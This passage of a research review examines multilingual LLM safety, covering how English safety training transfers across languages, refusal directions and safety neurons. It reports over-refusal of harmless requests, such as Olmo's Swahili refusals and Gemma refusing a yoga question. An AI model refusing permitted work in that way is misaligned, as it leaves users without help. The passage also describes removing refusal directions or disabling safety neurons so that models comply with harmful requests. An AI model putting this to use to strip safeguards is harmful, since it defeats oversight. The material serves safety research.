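Training the three models to imitate example answers made them all refuse more harmless requests outside English. DPO then reversed most of the increase in Llama and brought Apertus below its starting rate, but Olmo still refused seven times as many as it had before training. Olmo's refusal rate in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1% while its English rate hardly changed, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the problem. These figures may overstate the harm to users, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

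*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) describes an earlier method that generated multilingual safety data and, as a side effect, increased refusals of harmless prompts. But users of other languages don't always fare worse than English users. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study that found no clear division between English and African languages in refusals of harmless prompts.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) isolated the effect of English safety data by training two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy received 20,000 more instructions of the same kind, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. A judge model then chose the more helpful answer to harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It chose the copy without safety data in 57.9% of the English comparisons, but in fewer than half of those in Chinese,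 Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai (39.5% to 43.8%). The English safety data therefore made answers less helpful in English but not in the other languages.

Larger released models show no consistent pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared four of them with copies whose refusal direction they had removed, and counted how often the judge preferred the altered copy, a rate they call the safety cost. On average, it was higher outside English by 19.3 percentage points in Gemma 3 and 10.9 in Qwen2.5, about the same in Llama 3.3, and 10.3 points lower in Qwen3. Their conclusion that the safety cost is consistently higher for users of other languages therefore holds for only two of the four models.

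In those two models, the difference shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. Outright refusals explained most of the difference on the hardest of the three benchmarks but little of it on the other two. More often, the safety-trained model answered but gave less usable or less complete information, which a count of refusals would miss.

### Honesty, values and character

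These experiments measure toxicity, refusals and helpfulness. None of them tests whether a model trained in English to be honest, hold particular values or keep a certain character also does so in Korean or Swahili, so they don't show whether those traits stay the same across languages in current models.

*Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that prompts about ethics and morality were among those that drew relatively more unsafe answers outside English. The models tested are now old, and counting unsafe answers can miss differences in moral judgement. For example, a model could answer a dilemma safely in both English and Arabic but recommend a different choice in each.

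Success with one behaviour is a poor guide to success with another. Among Hong and colleagues' reward models, the English-trained Llama model was 1.4 points more accurate than the Chinese-trained one on Chinese safety questions, but 14 points less accurate on ordinary Chinese conversation.

Honesty may be especially hard to carry over from English to other languages, because an honest answer depends on what the model can recall in the language of the question, and facts may not transfer between languages, as Gaber and colleagues found with their models. Even if a model reported what it recalls equally faithfully in two languages, it could still give more false answers in the one where it recalls less.

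### Why the training carries over

English safety training could affect other languages because it changes components they share with English. The model might also convert a request in another language into something close to English before determining its response. Or its earlier training may already have included refusals in other languages, so the English examples only strengthen or restore that behavior.

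The neurons Li and colleagues identified are the best evidence here for components shared across languages. Some promoted words in many languages at once, whereas we would expect them to promote mainly English words if mGPT handled other languages by translating them into English. The researchers also started from mGPT and BLOOM models without preference training, so earlier safety examples are a less likely explanation.

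Internal translation is harder to test separately, because the middle layers that would convert Korean into an English-like form are themselves shared components that English training can change. The evidence from models' behavior is only suggestive. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports that GPT-OSS-20B, one of the safest models it tested, almost always refused in English, whatever the language of the request. But a model can write a stock refusal in English without having translated the request. According to *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, telling a model to "think in English" may also make it safer, though less useful in contexts specific to a language. That doesn't show what the model does without the instruction.

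Earlier multilingual data is hard to rule out as a cause of refusals in other languages because developers rarely publish their full training mixtures. In the tests for *How I Aligned Your Model*, the base version of Apertus 1.5 refused 34% of harmless requests in languages other than English before any safety training, although the judge couldn't score between 10% and 35% of its replies. The model had probably learned to refuse from its pretraining text. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) treats the languages of the pretraining text and the languages of the safety data as separate possible influences on refusal.

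To separate these effects, researchers would have to remove refusals in other languages from all the training text, teach refusal in English alone, and test the model on harmful requests in those other languages. Yoon and colleagues came closest, because they controlled all the instructions and safety data their two copies received. However, they did not control the pretraining of Qwen3-8B-Base, and they compared the copies only on harmless requests.

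## Is refusal the same inside the model in every language?

A model that refuses harmful requests in both English and Thai may have learned a separate way of refusing in each language, or requests in both languages may produce similar hidden states that trigger a single mechanism. Most research on this question uses the refusal direction, which researchers can compute in one language and test in another.

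### The refusal direction

For one layer and token position, the refusal direction introduced earlier is:

r = average hidden state on harmful requests − average hidden state on harmless requests

If both sets of requests are in the same language, the language average described earlier appears in both terms and cancels out.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a refusal direction for each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the part of each hidden state that lay along this direction, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

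Removal tests whether refusal depends on the direction, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. Neither test shows that a model recognises harm, as the yoga example makes clear. As with neurons, removal needs a control. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B. This cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2% and barely changed the score on a general knowledge exam (68.5 to 68.0). As controls, they removed two directions computed the same way at other points in the model. Removing one left refusal at 100%. Removing the other cut it to 55% but also lowered the score on a science test from 52.4 to 32.8.

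Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are more similar to each other than to those for refusing tasks the model can't do. But steering with any of them has much the same effect on behaviour, which the paper attributes to a common core of features.

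The made-up hidden states below, each with two numbers, show two ways refusal could fail outside English. The model refuses when the first number exceeds 4.

| Language | Average, harmless requests | Average, harmful requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 3) | (6, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Language A | (1, 5) | (3, 5.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Language B | (1, 7) | (1, 10) | (0, 3) |

In language A, harm moves the hidden state in nearly the same direction as in English, but the first number reaches only 3, so the model answers a typical harmful request. Harmful requests in language A trigger the same refusal mechanism as in English, but too weakly, and adding 2 to the first number would make the model refuse. In language B, harm changes only the second number. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but this does not affect the English mechanism. Any refusal in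 language B would have to come from a different mechanism, so removing the English direction would not stop it.

### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues translated a set of harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. They computed a refusal direction in one language, removed it from the model, and tested the model on 572 harmful requests in every language. In Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in the languages where the model normally refused.

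Directions computed in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Removing any one of them raised compliance to around 90% or higher in the other languages. The three languages use different scripts and belong to different families, so shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation.

Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages, but in Yoruba its compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. Gemma's refusals in Yoruba still depended largely on the English direction, since removing it raised compliance from 57% to 87%. Directions computed from Yoruba transferred poorly to other languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other models do.

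*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* gives some evidence from 12 European languages that refusal relies on a shared mechanism. It started from Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed. The average attack success rate was 10% for the released 8B model and 59% for the altered one. For the 70B models, the rates were 3% and 68%. The rate was higher in every language, but by different amounts. With the altered 8B model, it was only 26% in German, about a third of the English rate. The paper doesn't report which language the direction came from, so these results don't show that removing an English direction is enough to disable the shared mechanism.

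Wang and colleagues argue that the transfer works because the directions for different languages are roughly parallel. They are most closely parallel around the layers from which the researchers took them. If refusal works the same way in every language, something else must explain why models answer so many harmful requests in Yoruba. The researchers propose that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in languages other than English.

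### Does separation explain compliance?

Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table lists these scores beside the compliance rates of the unmodified models.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B: compliance | Separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Separation |
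|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.25 | 23.4% | 0.22 | 7.9% | 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the highest separation score in each model, but among the other languages the explanation fails for Llama and Qwen, where Yoruba has better separation than German and far higher compliance. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even when that group lies close to the harmless one.

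The score also doesn't measure where the two groups lie along the refusal direction. In the invented example, even if the groups in language A were perfectly distinct, the model would still answer most harmful requests, because both groups fall below the threshold.

A further experiment suggests that a request's position inside the model affects whether the model refuses it. Wang and colleagues found that harmful requests the models had answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones. When they shifted the answered requests towards the refused ones, by the average difference between the two groups, compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less in all six languages tested, which included Korean and Thai but not Yoruba.

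### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*) repeated the procedure in one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). The unmodified model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

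These starting points make the effects of removal hard to compare, because compliance in Tajik can rise by only 8 points. Ivanova therefore divides each rise by the largest rise possible:

corrected effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

In Belarusian, removing the English direction raised compliance from 0.24 to 0.99. The corrected effect is therefore (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.99, which means that nearly all refusals disappeared. The table gives the corrected effect for each pair of languages, calculated from the paper's compliance rates.

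| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The top row is strong evidence for a shared mechanism. The model rarely refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, but most of its refusals in those languages depend on the English direction.

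Ivanova concludes that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik have no reliable effect in any language. That fits most of the lower half of the table, but removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. A direction taken from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses can apparently still capture part of the shared mechanism.

The figures for Bashkir and Tajik as targets are less certain than the rest. A margin of 8 points in Tajik is about 46 of the 572 test requests, so a small error in the starting rate can change the corrected effect a lot. Still, the large negative values can't be explained by noise alone. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, whereas removing a refusal mechanism should raise it.

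These directions may be poor partly because of how the procedure builds them. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful training requests that the model showed no sign of refusing, so that the direction would reflect refusal. In Tajik, the same step may have left few requests to average. The choice of layer may also matter. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for the comparison, the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction is most like the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction is most like it around layers 20 to 25.

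Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse many requests in these languages through the English mechanism, although something limits the effect. Harmful and harmless requests were also poorly separated in Bashkir (0.05) and Tajik (0.07), compared with Belarusian (0.17) and English (0.36). In this model, unlike in the smaller Llama and Qwen models, the languages with poor separation are mostly the ones with high compliance.

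Translation errors could account for some of the difference, because the model would have no reason to refuse a request whose harmful part was lost in translation. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps more with Belarusian and Tajik than with Bashkir.

### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems to contradict the idea of a shared mechanism. For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, it measures how much of the English refusal direction appears in the difference between harmful and harmless requests:

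share of the English signal = (r in English · r in the other language) / (r in English · r in English)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the invented example, language A has a share of (4 × 2 + 0 × 0.5) / (4 × 4) = 50%, and language B has a share of zero. A negative share means harmful requests lie further from the English refusal region than harmless ones. The table shows the shares for direct translations, measured at layer 16 on the last token of the input.

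| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. Requests that native speakers rewrote to suit the local culture gave similar results, with 27.7% for Swahili in Llama.

The choice of harmless requests weakens this comparison. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a set of English–Twi translations, and the others from collections of general instructions. Subtracting an average over such different texts leaves differences in topic and style as well as harm. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the same harmless requests into every language, as did Ivanova.

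This flaw also affects the paper's finding that direct translations and culturally adapted requests produce almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.95 or more. The researchers subtracted the same average for harmless requests from both, so any quirk of that average would make the two directions more alike.

They also calculated how likely the models were to begin their answers with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the target language. Averaged over the models, the probability was about 0.2% in Twi, Amharic and Swahili, but 3.6% in Hausa, even though Hausa's share of the English signal was close to zero. The measure covers only a fixed list of phrases and misses refusals in an unexpected language, so these low figures don't show how often the models refused.

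### Reconciling the results

The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer. Wang and colleagues tested mostly languages with plenty of text, and their models refuse in nearly all of them. They and Ivanova chose the layer and token position by measuring the effect on refusal, whereas *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports its main figures for one fixed layer. That study has the best translations, because native speakers corrected them, but it changes nothing inside the model.

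A language can show a low share of the English signal and still share the English refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful requests in Twi, all through the English mechanism. An average over all the harmful requests would mostly reflect the 90% it didn't refuse, so it would contain little of the English direction, but removing that direction would still eliminate the refusals. Bashkir is a real example of a gap between geometry and behaviour. Its direction is almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, yet removing the English direction eliminates about 80% of its refusals.

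Aziz and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, because they also studied Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5 7B, at a neighbouring layer. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each request by its position along that direction. The AUROC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones was above 0.85 in most of their 23 languages, and the lowest figures were far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of the high figures came from languages in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

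However, the shares for Swahili and Amharic in the same model are negative, which implies that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones. A difference of one layer is unlikely to explain this. The harmless requests are a more likely cause, because Aziz and colleagues translated one set for all their languages. Their use of ten source languages may also have contributed.

Their results fit language A in the invented example. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored higher than harmless ones but lower than harmful requests in high-resource languages. The researchers also had to add more of the direction to reach the highest refusal rate.

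Languages can share a refusal mechanism without sharing every part of it. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) searched for five perpendicular directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in English, favoring those that also did so in 17 other languages. Only one of the five worked well across languages. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gap between harmful and harmless requests along that direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages, while the other four directions had gaps near zero or negative outside English. Even the direction that worked well overall failed in the lowest-resource languages, including Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní.

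Together, the interventions suggest that languages share a refusal mechanism, which many of them trigger weakly. The evidence against sharing is geometric, namely the low shares in African languages and the directions in Bashkir and Tajik that diverge from the English one. None of these studies found clear evidence for separate mechanisms, such as a language in which a model refuses reliably and keeps refusing after researchers remove the English direction.

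### Weak recognition or a weak trigger?

The trigger may be weak because the model distinguishes a harmful Swahili request from a harmless one but this doesn't lead it to refuse, or because it barely distinguishes the two. Aziz and colleagues argue mainly for the first explanation, but their harmless requests were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A classifier could separate a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe by topic alone.

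In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) repeated the test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a computer process. They trained classifiers only on English and tested them in nine other languages. The table gives AUROC for six of the ten languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
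|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

In Amharic, the classifiers did little better than guessing on the hard requests, a weakness that their high scores on the easy requests had hidden.

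To check whether poor translation was responsible, the researchers translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally, but in Qwen, AUROC fell by 0.21 for Telugu, 0.04 for Arabic and 0.02 for Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the check can't rule it out. The meaning of a hard request often depends on a single word, and mistranslating that word could reverse the meaning while barely changing the score for the whole sentence.

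Tokenization may explain part of the gap. Qwen's tokenizer uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, and languages with more tokens per word tended to show larger drops in AUROC. After Balani and Panda controlled for tokens per word and translation quality, the link between a language's resource level and its drop was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effect of tokenization from that of resource level. Hindi also uses many tokens per word in Qwen, slightly more than Amharic, but its AUROC dropped far less.

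A model may represent harm differently in Swahili than in English, so a classifier trained on English can fail in Swahili even if the model still has the information. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate classifier in each language, using harmful requests and harmless rewrites with the same sentence structure. In Qwen, Aya and Llama, AUROC was at least 0.85 for Swahili and all the better-resourced languages, but it approached 0.5, or chance, in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Harmful and harmless Swahili requests were still barely separated along the shared refusal direction. The models may therefore encode harm in Swahili in a form that seldom triggers refusal, and encode much less information about harm in Yoruba and Zulu. The Swahili classifiers could have succeeded partly by detecting individual words, because the rewrites replace harmful phrases with harmless ones.

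Adding the direction doesn't always produce a refusal. When Aziz and colleagues used their classifier to decide when to strengthen refusal, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful Amharic requests rose only from 4% to 32%. Across the six low-resource languages, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered, so Qwen answered those despite the added direction. In Gemma, the figure was 6%, so nearly all the remaining failures came from the classifier. The same direction can thus be present in two models but be far less effective at producing refusals in one. A direction shared across languages also doesn't require shared safety neurons, because different neurons could move the hidden state the same way in each language.

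## Safety neurons and pathways shared between languages

Several 2026 studies searched for the components that make a model refuse in each language, then compared the lists to see whether languages share refusal neurons as well as the refusal direction. Fei Shen and Tat-Seng Chua co-authored all four such studies described here, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

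### Finding the components

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. In each language, they gave a model 802 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. They use "neuron" for a row or column of an attention matrix, not for a feed-forward unit. To score a neuron, they disabled it and measured how far the model's output representation moved. In each layer, they then took one list away from another:

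safety neurons = top 3% on harmful requests − top 3% on ordinary requests

In a layer with 10,000 such neurons, each list would have 300. If 280 appeared on both lists, the other 20 on the harmful list would be the safety neurons. This subtraction should remove neurons that are important for requests of any kind. A language's shared safety neurons are those also on the English list.

*Who Bridges Safety?* looks at feed-forward neurons instead. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to refusals and made a similar subtraction. They then linked safety neurons in neighbouring layers into "pathways". Two neurons were linked if they were active together more consistently on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if resetting the earlier neuron to its average on ordinary requests changed the later one much more than resetting a random neuron did. A language's shared pathways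 are again those it has in common with English.

One study searched attention matrices and the other searched feed-forward layers, so neither can confirm the units the other found. They could still replicate the same pattern.

### Disabling the shared set

Both teams disabled all of a language's safety components, then only the shared ones, and compared each set with a random set of the same size. The table shows the rise in attack success rate, in percentage points, on a translated set of harmful requests called AdvBench-x.

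| Model and components | All safety components | Random | Shared components only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attention | 36.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, attention | 25.9 | −0.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 28.9 | 2.8 | 21.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, feed-forward | 50.2 | 0.1 | 59.1 | −0.2 |

Both searches clearly find components that matter for refusal, because random sets did little damage. The evidence about sharing is less consistent.

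In Zhang and colleagues' figures, disabling the shared neurons does about a third as much damage as disabling the full set in Qwen3 and a sixth as much in Llama, yet they describe the damage as comparable. Only the full-set averages include English, but one language out of seven can't account for a gap that wide. They also conclude that the other languages "lack autonomous defense mechanisms" and rely strictly on neurons shared with English. If so, disabling the shared neurons should have removed most of the refusals.

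The feed-forward results for Qwen3 have the opposite problem, since disabling part of the set did more harm than disabling all of it. On MultiJail, another multilingual test, the rises were 35.2 points for part of the set and 33.5 for all of it. That difference could be noise, but the 9-point gap on AdvBench-x is less likely to be. The unshared pathways may include neurons the model needs to write a usable harmful answer, so disabling them too would make some attacks fail.

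Neither team disabled the unshared components alone. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) did so in *One Anchor for All*, using a model that accepts images as well as text. They counted a feed-forward neuron as shared only if it responded to harm in both images and text, in English and at least one other language. When the harm was in the text, disabling the shared neurons raised the attack success rate from 19.6% to 51.0%, compared with 26.4% for the language-specific remainder and 20.3% for random neurons. Much of the protection from feed-forward safety neurons therefore seems to come from a shared group, while the attention results point to a larger role for unshared components.

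In all these experiments, "shared" means shared with English. A neuron needed for refusals in Bengali, Thai and Korean, but not in English, would count as language-specific. The results therefore can't show that English is central to the mechanism. Repeating the comparison with Korean as the reference language would test whether it is.

Zhang and colleagues also report that languages with fewer safety neurons are less safe, but their descriptions of the sets' sizes conflict, so at least one must be wrong. In Qwen3, 94.2% of the top neurons for ordinary English requests are also on the harmful list, compared with 90.8% for Bengali. Both lists have the same length, so Bengali should have about 1.6 times as many safety neurons as English, not fewer. By the same calculation, the English set should contain less than 0.2% of the attention neurons. Yet when the researchers trained only the English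 safety neurons, they trained 0.51% to 0.57% of all the model's weights.

### Training only the safety neurons

For that training, Zhang and colleagues translated the 802 harmful English requests and their refusals into the other languages and updated only the English safety neurons. They repeated the training with English data only, and with random neurons in place of the safety neurons. The table gives average attack success rates on MultiJail.

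| Model | Unmodified | Safety neurons, English data | Random neurons, translated data | Safety neurons, translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 13.1% | 2.2% |

Training the chosen neurons worked best in every model. The paper calls the benefit of training random neurons marginal, but that is true only of Qwen3 on this test. In Gemma and Llama, training random neurons gave over 60% of the improvement from training the chosen ones on MultiJail, and over 80% on AdvBench-x. Much of the gain in those two models comes from the translated examples, whichever neurons are trained.

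English data alone gave erratic results. On AdvBench-x, it raised Gemma's attack success rate from 7.8% to 42.9%. *Who Bridges Safety?* trained feed-forward pathways in the same model on English data, and the rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2%. English training may therefore transfer better through some components than others, though the two studies also differed in their data and training settings. *One Anchor for All* also reports large gains from English data. When the harm was in the text, its Llama model's rate fell from 14.7% to 2.8%. But that average covers Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish, which all have plenty of training text, so it is weak evidence for languages such as Bengali or Swahili.

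Training only a small share of a model's weights can also protect its other abilities. Training all of Gemma's weights reduced its score on a general knowledge exam from 79.0% to 12.9%, while training only the safety neurons left it at 79.4%. A score of 12.9% is worse than random guessing, so the full training run probably failed in a way that better settings could have avoided.

### Training pathways

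*Who Bridges Safety?* retrained 0.46% to 0.71% of the weights, all in the English safety pathways, on translated requests and refusals. The table shows attack success rates before and after retraining.

| Model and language | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 1.0% → 0.0% | 2.5% → 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bengali | 6.7% → 0.6% | 20.3% → 4.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 5.2% → 0.0% | 14.6% → 2.9% |
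| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 1.5% → 0.6% | 14.6% → 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 40.1% → 2.1% | 49.5% → 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 48.6% → 1.4% | 37.8% → 5.7% |

The method works well by this measure without making the models refuse many more harmless requests. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3.

To measure how much of the gain carries over between languages, the researchers left one language at a time out of the training data. Training without Bengali examples lowered Gemma's Bengali rate on MultiJail from 13.0% to 7.3%. Zhang and colleagues did the same with Llama, whose Bengali rate fell from 66% to 13% on one test and from 73% to 15% on the other. Safety training can therefore improve a language even without examples in that language, although including them helps further.

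The starting attack success rates are too inconsistent for comparisons between the studies. Both used GPT-4o to judge the answers, but the unmodified Llama's rate for Bengali on AdvBench-x is 73% in one study and 40% in the other. Even within *Who Bridges Safety?*, Gemma's starting rate for Bengali on MultiJail is 20.3% in one table and 13.0% in another.

Linking neurons into pathways may add little. In Gemma, training the pathways left a MultiJail rate of 2.3%, compared with 2.9% for training all the safety neurons, linked or not. The difference is much larger in Qwen3, but the pattern is strange:

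| Components trained in Qwen3 | Number | Attack success rate on MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways found from joint activity | 4,773 | 23.5% |
| Pathways found by either test | 5,038 | 8.3% |
| All safety neurons | 7,050 | 23.7% |

Each set contains the one above it. Adding 265 components apparently cut the rate by 15 points, and adding another 2,012 erased that reduction. An unstable training run could produce this pattern as easily as a real difference between pathways and neurons. Repeating the training would distinguish the two explanations.

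As with attention, random controls show that the choice of components matters much more in some models than in others. In Llama, training random pathways lowered the average MultiJail rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, and training the chosen ones lowered it to 5.0%. In Qwen3, training random pathways lowered the rate only from 28.1% to 26.9%, while training the chosen ones lowered it to 8.3%.

### How much do the lists overlap?

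Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly compared lists of safety neurons for ten languages in Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts text and images (*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*). To build the lists, they scored each feed-forward neuron by its average activation times the size of its output weights. They kept the top 3% in each layer on harmful inputs, then removed those that also ranked high on harmless inputs.

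The lists for French, Spanish and German overlapped by about 55% to 60%, while the Chinese list overlapped with those of Indo-European languages by about 30% to 40%. Two random lists of this size would overlap by at most 3%. Safety neurons are thus partly shared and partly tied to the language, and related languages share more of them, as they do with language-specific neurons. In training, neurons found in German improved safety in French and Spanish more than neurons found in Chinese did, which fits this pattern.

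The method may exaggerate the overlap between languages. A neuron's output weights are the same in every language, so neurons with large output weights tend to rank high on every language's list. To obtain refusals during the search, the researchers also added a prompt that said the input was harmful and told the model to refuse. If the harmless inputs lacked that prompt, some "safety neurons" may respond to the instruction rather than to the harmful content, and repeating its wording across languages would make the lists more alike.

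A control experiment by Shi and colleagues contradicts their claim that the neurons they chose are irreplaceable targets for training. When the harm was in the image, training the chosen neurons lowered the attack success rate from 30.7% to 6.2%. Training random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 7.7%, a reduction 94% as large.

### Do the same components turn up again?

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) proposes extending safety to low-resource languages without retraining, on the assumption that a small set of feed-forward neurons influences safety. The method is more dependable if researchers find the same neurons whichever harmful requests they use to identify them.

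Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with four published search methods. They ran each on ten sets of harmful requests, mostly in English, and divided the number of components found every time by the number found at least once. One method, which looks for whole layers, gave results they couldn't reproduce. The table shows the range across models for the other three, with two scoring rules for single weights.

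| Components | Overlap of ten lists | After removing components for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, scored by effect on loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, scored by effect on output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights of a small added safety module | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The third row matters most here because its method scores rows and columns in nearly the same way as Zhang and colleagues. The multilingual studies also subtract the components for ordinary requests, and the lists overlapped much less after this step.

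The figures understate how much the lists share, because a component missing from just one of the ten lists counts as a failure. Suppose ten lists each have 100 neurons, of which 70 are on every list and 30 are on no other. Any two lists share 70 of their 130 distinct neurons, an overlap of 0.54, but all ten share only 70 of 370, an overlap of 0.19, even though 70% of each list is the same.

The lists also partly reflect which harmful requests the researchers used. Nine of the ten sets of requests came from one collection. In Llama 3 8B, adding the last of these nine reduced the overlap by 3%, whereas adding the set from a different source reduced it by 24%.

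Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, give evidence that the set of safety neurons is stable. They compared each model before and after safety training and chose the 20,000 feed-forward neurons whose activations had changed most, about 3% to 6% of the total. Copying these neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the model without safety training recovered over 90% of the safety improvement, while copying those of random neurons had no effect. The chosen neurons also improved safety on three further sets of harmful requests, and repeated trials found essentially the same group.

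These results are compatible with the low overlaps. A model may have more components that can support refusal than any one search selects, which would explain how Chen and colleagues found that one list works on other datasets even though Li and colleagues found that other datasets produce different lists. A check in *Who Bridges Safety?* also supports this explanation. With a stricter threshold, the search found pathways in Qwen3 that overlapped by only 0.41 with the original ones, yet disabling them still gave an attack success rate of 77.2%, compared with 79.4% for the originals.

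We can't yet say whether language neurons are more stable, because none of the language studies described earlier ran a comparable test. Searching for language neurons with ten different corpora and scoring the results as Li and colleagues did would allow a direct comparison.

### Safety and general ability

Disabling safety neurons can leave other abilities intact. In Qwen3-VL, disabling the set that Shi and colleagues found raised the attack success rate from 19.6% to 58.4% when the harmful content was in the text. The score on multilingual mathematics problems rose from 67.7% to 69.2%, and a score for combined image and language skills fell from 66.6 to 66.1. By these tests, the safety set is detachable, like the best sets of language neurons and unlike most of the subject sets.

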